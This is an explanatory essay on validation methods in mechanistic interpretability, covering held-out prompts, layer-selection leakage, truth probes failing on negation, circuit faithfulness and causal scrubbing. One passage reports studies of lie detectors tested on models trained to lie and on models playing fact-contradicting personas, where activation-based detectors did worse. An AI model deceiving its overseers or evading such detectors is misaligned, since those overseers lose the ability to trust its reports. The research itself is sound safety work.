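These papers show that researchers can preregister interpretability studies with little money and no institution behind them. They don't show how common the practice is, because a search for preregistered studies finds only those. To estimate a rate, someone would have to sample interpretability papers without regard to their methods and count those with a prediction and pass mark recorded before the result. The affiliations listed on these papers don't show that leading laboratories avoid preregistration either, since a laboratory could keep such records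 internally. However, in its published advice, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks for a proxy task but not a recorded prediction, which suggests that preregistration isn't its usual practice.

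## Testing on held-out prompts and models

Recording a prediction does little good if the researcher then tests it on the prompts that suggested it. Writing new prompts takes almost no effort, but testing a claim about language models in general may require someone to train another model.

### Setting data aside

It is safest to divide the data before anyone has seen a result. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions, did this for a task in which the language model Qwen must copy a value planted earlier in the prompt. The researchers generated 3,072 new prompts and kept the 2,612 that met their conditions, chiefly that Qwen scored the planted value clearly higher than two distractors. They divided 1,536 of these into separate sets, including sets for discovering attention heads, confirming them and running a final test. They ordered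 the prompts using a hash function, which turns each prompt into an effectively random number, so they couldn't save the easy ones for the final test.

Held-out prompts share the limits of the collection they come from. On the unfiltered prompts, Qwen produced the right next token only 24.45% of the time. A successful final test therefore supports a claim about prompts on which Qwen can already tell the planted value from the distractors, and not about copying in general. How far a result extends depends on what is new in the test:

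| What is new | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same template | The finding was not luck with particular names or objects | Every prompt may share a flaw in the template |
| Templates for the same task | The finding does not depend on one wording | Ordinary text may be unlike all the templates |
| Source of text | An interpretation holds outside one collection of text | It may be peculiar to this network |
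| Training seed | This way of training tends to produce the mechanism | Other designs or training texts may not |
| Model | Models that differ in size, design or training text share the mechanism | It may be absent from kinds of model that nobody tested |

A training seed sets the random numbers that a training run starts from, so the same recipe with two different seeds gives two different networks. A test does not necessarily include the tests in the rows above it. For example, a researcher who finds the same kind of head in nine training runs, but uses one template throughout, still doesn't know whether the finding holds for other templates.

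Tests on a new seed or model also need a definition of "the same mechanism". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 of a layer to do the same job in two networks. The claim has to describe something that can recur, and Trott suggests five possibilities: the component's function, its depth in the network, when it appears in training, its connections to other components, and its geometric arrangement.

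Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every network, after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in how strong this attention was. Their depth varied considerably more. A prediction about when such a head will appear would therefore probably hold for a new seed, while a prediction about its layer might not. The study measured only attention, and Trott notes that this is not enough to establish what a head does.

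### How test data leak into earlier choices

Held-out data stop being held out once they influence a choice. In probing studies that choice is often the layer. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time at every one of a model's 32 layers, and a researcher scores all 32 versions on the same 200 test prompts. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032.

If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032 ≈ 0.77, which is about 2.07 standard errors too high. Errors at neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual overestimate would be smaller. But the researcher would also report that one layer is special, when in this example none is.

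*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this leak in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. It compared choosing the layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data, in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting parameters. Using the validation data lowered the chosen layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the network's output only because it was chosen on the test data. In one of these, switching to the validation data turned an advantage of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

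The intermediate layer kept its advantage in 11 combinations, and the largest advantage was 0.202. However, an untrained copy of that network showed the same pattern, so the advantage came from the network's design and not from training, which a clean split of the data could not have revealed.

The same problem arises with any setting that researchers tune, such as steering strength or a threshold. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) studied 2,047 datasets from machine learning in general and found that picking the best configuration by its test score was the most universal leak it examined. The author had reserved some of the datasets to confirm the finding, and the standardised effect was 0.92 in those and 0.94 in the datasets used for discovery.

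Researchers can avoid the leak by choosing the layer using only the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The researchers chose the earliest layer with the highest average score before using the evaluation sets. Agarwal and colleagues went further in their study of sign errors and committed the layers and the data split to Git before computing any held-out number.

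*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) chose where to intervene, how strongly, and at what threshold using training and development data, while the evaluation set stayed sealed. The paper describes this as legitimate but not blind, because earlier results had already given reason to think the configuration would work. The sealed test can still show whether the configuration works on new cases, but not how one picked without those earlier results would have done.

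A random split can also leak information between the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for whether a passage contradicts what a model has memorised. The dataset pairs each passage that has a conflict with a near-copy that has none. A random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, and a probe that relies on their resemblance then gives the wrong answer. At layer 8 the probe's accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it rose to 0.56 when the researchers kept each pair together. Near-copies usually have the same label, in which case the leak raises the score. A researcher who makes two prompts by swapping the names in one sentence should therefore keep both on the same side of the split.

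When shared software leaks test data into training data, the error can affect everyone who uses it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that training and test examples overlap in delphi, a library for generating and scoring explanations of features. The researchers found the overlap while copying the library's sampling procedure for another purpose, and they list it among the results they had not preregistered.

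### A neuron whose meaning depended on the text

Even a clean split between exploratory and confirmatory data can give the wrong answer if both halves come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from a single dataset through BERT and read those that activated each neuron most. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but when the researchers tried to confirm these early results on a second dataset, many of the meanings disappeared.

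The main example is neuron 221 in the last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences it responded to most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people handling objects, such as pulling out a document or a walkie-talkie. Testing the song interpretation on more Quora questions would very probably have confirmed it.

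To find out how common this was, the researchers used four datasets totalling 624,712 sentences. They tested 25 random neurons and 33 random directions in the activations, with 29 random sets of sentences for comparison. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random set, and noted any pattern. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern was not even evidence that the neuron was a meaningful unit.

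Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. BERT also places sentences on similar subjects close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. The readers also contributed, since one found about 0.5 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

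Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset and for less than one in a million in all four. The observed rates were far higher, at 23% to 30% in a single dataset and 1.9% in all four. But only about one in fourteen of the relationships that looked steady in a single dataset held in all four.

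The experiment examined one model, mostly its last layer, and measured activation at a single position in each text, so its percentages don't transfer to other networks. Later researchers have followed the paper's recommendation to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew the top examples for each neuron from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and found that each neuron's examples came from at least two of those datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

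### Truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The statements covered six subjects, such as animals, cities and scientific facts. To check that a probe had detected something general about truth, they held out a whole subject rather than a random sample, training on five and testing on the sixth. The probes classified statements about the held-out subject fairly well.

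Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer Meta model, and tested them on negated versions of some statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
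|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

For the last column, the researchers trained new probes on every unnegated dataset, including the scientific facts themselves, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did little better than guessing. The results for companies were similar, though one probe trained without negations reached 0.555.

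A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every fact it had classified correctly, so it would score about 0.18 on the negated facts. The actual scores fall between 0.18 and chance, so the probes had learned neither whether a statement is true nor whether it would be true without the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training statements.

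Later studies measure the same failure with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If the true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and the false ones 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC doesn't depend on where a researcher sets the threshold between "true" and "false", so a probe can rank statements well and still have poor accuracy if its threshold is wrong for the new statements.

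Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that when a probe fails on negated statements, the problem is in the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, passed on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model. This is good evidence that the failure is not universal, but passing required only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, so the test was very weak. The researchers also chose the layer by how well it separated true statements from false ones, using statements that included negated ones, so the test was not entirely held out.

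The choice of layer can greatly affect how well a probe works on new kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly. A researcher who tested only on new statements of the original kind would have had no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 5.

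This doesn't explain the failure in LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed its last few layers. Size doesn't explain it either, since the smaller Llama-2-13B passed on four subjects by Bao's standard. The studies also used different measures, which may partly explain why their results differ. Even in a good layer, Poulis and colleagues' probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts, and generalised poorly to statements the model has to work out by counting or arithmetic.

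Other changes to the test have given mixed results. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to held-out statements in chat format. The probe still performed well, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, but the paper warns that such probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing a persona that contradicts the facts, and reported failures.

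The hardest held-out case for a lie detector is a model trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked whether existing models of this kind believed the opposite of what they said, and found that many did not. Earlier results on those models are therefore hard to interpret. When the researchers told 31 open-weight models to lie, all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie whose beliefs they had verified, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the model's written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification tended to select models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

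### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is supposed to drop the name that occurs twice and output the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts where this procedure should fail. They inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" before the one in which John gives someone a drink, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. They also made a harder version by adding another sentence about Mary, and used 200 prompts of each kind.

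They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so the ideal value is 1:

| Times the correct name occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit | Faithfulness after adding connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 | – |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

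The circuit did better on the altered prompts than the model it was meant to explain. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the model performed worse when the prompts were altered, while the circuit's performance mostly held up. Someone who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have counted this as a success.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers evaluate circuits, which is to replace every connection outside the circuit with its average. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections that carry the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none that carry a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the evaluation therefore cut off the second "Mary", and the circuit detected only the repeated "John". In the full model, one of the heads that suppress a name divided its attention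 about equally between the two repeated names. Testing more prompts from the original templates couldn't have exposed this, because "Mary" occurs only once in each.

The researchers then restored the missing connections to the original circuit, which has 26 heads and 110 connections. Adding 10 connections for the second "Mary", and 10 more for the third, brought faithfulness below 1 again, and a new search found no additional heads that mattered. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is a fair claim about which heads take part, but the circuit as originally drawn did not generalise. The rule "drop the repeated name" also cannot fully explain how the model chooses correctly between two repeated names, and the repaired circuits lose more than a fifth of the model's logit difference.

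*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper also found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task.

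Studies that look at finer detail find larger differences between templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two clearly separate groups of circuits when GPT-2 small matched verbs to subjects in different templates. Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can differ greatly and still do the same computation, so comparisons like these need repeated searches on one template as a baseline.

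Some circuits pass tests on held-out prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement by transferring its activations between prompts with singular and plural subjects. In the original template, this moved the model's preference 83% of the way to its natural value for the other grammatical number. The figure was 82% with 13 new subjects, 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs, and between 81% and 88% with altered templates. The simplest template was an exception, because activations from other templates worked in it but its own did not work well in the others. A researcher who had started with that template would have found a result that did not generalise.

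*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests varying the prompts earlier, during exploration. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both on held-out prompts, while a circuit of the same size found on only one of the tasks was not. Mixing templates during exploration may therefore produce a hypothesis that is more likely to pass the held-out test, but the researcher then needs a new template for that test.

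### Blind predictions on 300 networks

A claim about how networks of a certain kind work should hold in networks trained after the researcher made the claim. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (listed for ICML 2026), Bugaud builds a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate around this idea.

In the first stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, along with the criterion for making it, and preregisters both before generating the test data. The researcher then applies the criterion blind to new networks. In the second stage, the researcher intervenes on the mechanism, with controls, and measures how the effect grows with the size of the intervention. In the last stage, the researcher keeps every setting fixed and tests whether the claim, rather than the network's performance, generalises to conditions unlike the original ones.

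Bugaud demonstrates the procedure on Elman networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their internal state back in at each step. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of this state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the blind predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold Bugaud had registered, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right (precision), and the criterion identified 92.0% of the actual positives (recall).

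The thresholds rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which suggests they were hard to meet. In the intervention stage, altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases. The claim then held in all 160 cases tested with frozen settings at 12.5 times the original scale.

If those 160 cases were independent, a true success rate below 0.05^(1/160), or 98.1%, would have produced 160 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Few researchers who study language models could match this precision, because each case may require another trained model. Trott used nine seeds per model size, which is many for this field, but nine successes out of nine would only make a rate below 0.05^(1/9), or 72%, implausible by the same standard.

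Elman networks are simple and take so little compute to train that a researcher can train hundreds of them. The demonstration shows that the procedure can distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones in that setting, but it does not show that anything similar holds in a transformer. Its first stage makes it harder to look at the test networks early than in a study of GPT-2 small, because those networks did not exist when Bugaud fixed the criterion. A researcher could still train other networks from the same recipe in private. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be to register a criterion on a few seeds from a public family such as Pythia and apply it to seeds that nobody on the team has examined.

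### How common held-out testing is

No published survey appears to have counted how many interpretability papers test their claims on held-out data. *Position* (2026) comes closest, but it audited ten well-known papers for whether they disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims. Claims about how common held-out testing is therefore rely on examples and on researchers' descriptions of their field.

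Probing and steering researchers adopted data splitting from machine learning, where a classifier's score on its own training data is weak evidence that it works. The 2026 study of safety-relevant behaviours selects layers using only the training set and notes that McKenzie and colleagues did the same in 2025. Such splits are not always enough, though. Azaria and Mitchell held out an entire subject, which is more than many studies do, and still missed the problem with negation.

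Circuit researchers have tested on held-out prompts less often. Nainani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers typically analyse circuits only on the prompt format used to find them. They named a few exceptions, including circuits for arithmetic and for comparing years, but described most of those checks as qualitative. Wang and colleagues had tried prompts with both names repeated on the full model, but not on the circuit.

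Benchmarks have begun to change this. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables, has a public test set for quick development and a private one for its leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on it. The private set protects against tuning a method to the answers, but it tests only the method, and only on tasks the organisers chose. A researcher who uses the winning method to make a claim about a new behaviour still has to test that claim. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field still lacked, among other things, standard stress tests for interpretability hypotheses and benchmarks on tasks that nobody has cherry-picked.

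### Claims about a single prompt

Some researchers want to trace how one model produces one answer, without generalising, and they can reasonably argue that a claim about one prompt needs no test on others. Trott describes the same distinction in older terms, between idiographic research, which characterises an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. For idiographic research, mapping the circuit in one network may be enough.

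The reply is correct if the claim covers only the model and prompt that were tested. For example, a researcher may say that replacing a certain activation on "The Colosseum is in" with its value from the Louvre prompt raises this model's logit for "Paris" by a given amount. Rerunning the experiment will give practically the same number, so there is no sampling error. The measured effect on this prompt is real even if the researcher searched thousands of activations to find this one.

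Most interesting descriptions cover more than a single prompt. A researcher who calls a head a "name mover" is claiming something about what it does with names in general, and one name isn't enough to show that. The same applies to "this neuron detects songs", and to any claim that uses "usually" or "the model". Readers also can't tell from a claim about one prompt how typical that prompt is. If a researcher traced fifty prompts and published the one with the tidiest circuit, the account of that prompt may be accurate and still describe something the model rarely does.

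*Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes the scope explicit by defining the reported number as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. It then calculates a confidence interval for that average. In a single-prompt study, the input distribution contains only one prompt. The interval can cover interventions the researcher did not try on that prompt, some of which can be held back for a test, but it does not cover other prompts.

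## Causal interventions as a test of the hypothesis

A finding can replicate on new prompts without explaining how the model works. For example, a probe may reliably detect a fact in the activations even though the model never uses that fact. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

A causal intervention can be exploratory, as when a researcher patches all 156 components of GPT-2 small and reports the largest effect. It is confirmatory if the researcher names the component and predicts the direction and size of the effect beforehand. For example, a researcher who had found the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small by exploring might reasonably predict that ablating all three on new prompts would at least halve the logit difference. That prediction would have failed. When Wang and colleagues knocked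 out these heads, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. A researcher who had predicted only that there would be an effect could have counted the 5% drop as a success.

Predicting the direction of an ablation's effect matters because researchers can explain a rise in the score as easily as a fall, as they did for the heads that write against the correct answer. They also need a predicted size, since almost any ablation changes the output a little, and with 100,000 prompts even a trivial change is statistically significant.

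Researchers can make a more demanding prediction by specifying which answer the model will give instead. Many kinds of damage make a model worse at naming cities, but few make it write "Paris" in place of "Rome".

### What to compare the effect with

Researchers need to know what the same intervention would do to parts of the model that the hypothesis leaves out, so one control is to ablate an equal number of random components. Nanda and Lieberum ran a similar test on a small network that had learned modular addition. They thought the network relied on a few key frequencies. Removing those frequencies greatly increased its error, while removing other frequencies at random had no effect. If a chosen set of heads has a larger effect than each of 100 random sets, the chance of this happening by luck is 1/101, or about 1%.

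This control can be too easy to beat, since most heads contribute little to any one task. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads is fairer. An even harder comparison would use heads that also attend to names but have no role in the proposed circuit.

The second control matches the size of the perturbation. Adding a long enough vector to the activations will disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction, so a researcher who steers with a chosen vector should also try random vectors of the same length. Ablations should be matched in size too, because if two features have directions of equal length, setting one from 8 to zero moves the activations eight times as far as setting the other from 1 to zero. A perturbation can also be too small. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that adding random noise may have no effect on an activation much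 larger than the noise, even if the model depends on that activation.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing so that researchers would not have to invent a new intervention for every hypothesis. The method derives the intervention from the hypothesis by making every swap of activations between inputs that should not harm the model's performance if the hypothesis is true.

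Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant.

The researcher first writes the network and the explanation as computational graphs, diagrams in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one calculation to another. The researcher then matches each node of the explanation to a part of the network.

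The algorithm picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. For each part that appears in the explanation, it randomly chooses another input on which that part should compute the same thing. For part A it can use (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It cannot use this input for part B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. For part C it can use any input. Part A should not depend on the second and third numbers, so the algorithm also replaces those with numbers from random inputs.

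It then runs the network on this mixture and scores the output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). The score is usually the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After many repetitions, the researcher calculates

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the average loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A result of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average. A result of 0% means that the explanation did no better than assuming the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs.

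Redwood Research prefers swaps to zero or mean ablation because a swap removes the information an activation carries while keeping the activation realistic. This fits what researchers usually mean by an unimportant component, one whose activation carries no information relevant to the task, even if later layers still need a normal-looking activation. Suppose a model has a backup component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Zero ablation would make the main component look useless, while a swap would feed the model wrong information and reveal that the model relies on the main component.

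### Checking parentheses

The Redwood team first applied the method to an explanation it had already reached by informal exploration. It had studied a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The model classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

The team thought that two heads compared the number of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checked the nesting, making sure that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. It tested this explanation and several refinements:

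| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, and a third checks the nesting | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| As above, and those two heads get the count from a particular first-layer head | 88% |
| The third head combines separate nesting checks at every position | 77% |
| As above, with a more accurate account of what the first-layer head measures | 84% |
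| Both detailed accounts together | 72% |

The high-level claims recovered 88% to 93%, and the more detailed ones recovered less. More specific explanations normally score lower because they permit more swaps. The last explanation in the table mixes up to 51 inputs in a single run. But the drop to 72% also means that some details were wrong or missing. For example, the team had evidence that another head detected some nesting errors and passed them on.

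The team acknowledges that the first score, 88%, would not have revealed on its own that the two heads also check the opening parenthesis. Their earlier plots of each head's contribution to the answer showed this more clearly.

The percentages also look better than they are. In this dataset, 26% of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of

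−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57.

The intact model's loss was 0.0003 and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30, so this constant guess, with a loss of 0.57, would recover about (4.30 − 0.57) / 4.30 = 87%. The simplest explanation is barely better than the constant guess, and the most detailed one, with a loss of 1.22, is much worse.

The team later pointed this out and apologised for omitting the comparison. It still considers the result meaningful because the scrubbed model makes extremely confident predictions, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. It expected the model to do much better than a constant guess once its confidence was adjusted. That is plausible, but the team did not report a test of it. Confident mistakes also raise the shuffled loss, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

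### Induction heads

The second case concerned the better-known explanation that some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely to come next.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies values from the positions that match. In the simple account of induction, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, while the keys come from a first-layer head that copies information about the preceding token to each position.

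The team tested this account in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, using web texts that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are percentages of this 0.053 difference. The scores for parentheses use a different baseline, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

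| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First refinement: include the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Second refinement: let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Third refinement: keep the previous-token head and three heads that look for copies of the current token fully intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
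| Fourth refinement: treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovered only 35%. Testing its three parts separately would have given scores of at least 51%. The result did not surprise the team, nor apparently the researchers behind the original account. When the team described the experiment, some of those researchers guessed the figure roughly correctly.

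The third refinement scored a higher percentage than the fourth, but the team preferred the fourth because it made more specific claims about what the heads do.

Only the first row tests a hypothesis that existed before the experiment. The team changed the hypothesis after each result and scored the new version on the same texts and replacement texts. The rise from 35% to 86% is therefore exploratory, as are the refinements for parentheses.

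### Wrong explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small artificial networks whose workings were known. One network added four digits in a fixed order. The authors wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order, and the scrubbed loss generally rose as the hypotheses became more wrong. They also found that some false hypotheses passed the test.

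The main reason was cancellation. One network added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis was that the network ignored the last number. Under this hypothesis, the algorithm may replace the last number with one from another list. Half of the time it has the same value, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is

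0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2,

which equals the intact network's error, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

Comparing the errors list by list would reveal the problem. The error changes by 2 in half of the cases, so the average absolute change is 1. Cancellation is most likely when the model does the task badly, because the swaps can then improve more of its answers, offsetting the ones they worsen.

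In the comments, one reader argued that researchers should compare the outputs of the scrubbed and intact models. The reply was that some variation in the outputs is just noise, which an explanation of why a model does well on average shouldn't have to reproduce. The reader answered that a mechanism might only add noise on one set of texts but matter on another. Comparing average losses is enough to test an explanation of why the average loss is low, but testing a claim about how the model computes its answers requires comparing the outputs for each input.

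Redwood Research listed other ways for a wrong explanation to pass. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one the model uses. It also scores an explanation too highly if the explanation leaves out components that work against the correct answer, as some heads do in the indirect-object circuit. And it checks only what a node computes, not how, so a node labelled "sorts the list" will pass whatever sorting algorithm the network uses. To test the algorithm, a researcher has to divide it into several nodes.

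Making a hypothesis more specific can raise its score for a bad reason. In the parentheses model, the team split the third head's input into parts and took each part from a different string. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because the mixing diluted a signal of imbalance that the hypothesis did not account for. The team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate and suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis allows, which in this case would have brought the score back to 77%.

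Researchers also have some freedom in how they draw the model's graph, since they may replace it with any graph that gives the same outputs. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, another version of the write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes this freedom as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that their "biggest regret" was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. An author also regretted calling the method a test of hypotheses, and would rather have described it as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the truth. As with any test, a score of 100% cannot prove an explanation right, because false hypotheses can make true predictions. A score such as 84% is a harder problem, because nobody has established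 how wrong an explanation has to be to get it.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work, later said its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to stop doing interpretability research. He thinks few people adopted the method because it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method on many toy models with some success, and that an existing explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well.

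### Six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took six circuits from earlier work and listed the properties an ideal circuit should have. Two of the circuits came from transformers built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models and covered induction, indirect objects, variable names in Python documentation, and choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

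The three strict tests ask the following:

- Equivalence: do the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on between 40% and 60% of prompts?
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, is the performance of what remains statistically unrelated to that of the full model?
- Minimality: does removing any connection from the circuit matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it?

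Both built circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The circuits for indirect objects and later years failed all three.

The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher and ignores the margin. A circuit that scores 1% below the model on every prompt would fail completely. The independence test can be too lenient, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show a relationship, which can also happen when the test is too weak to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, so the induction circuit's pass is less reliable than the other circuits' failures.

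They also compared the four circuits from trained models with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and later years were more faithful to the full model than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that neither circuit is an arbitrary selection, but a random circuit is easier to beat than its size suggests. If a task needed 50 particular connections, and a random circuit included each with a probability of 90%, it would contain all 50 only

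0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

of the time. A better test of whether a circuit is the right size is to remove parts of it. About half of the connections in the later-years circuit and 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit could go without much effect on faithfulness.

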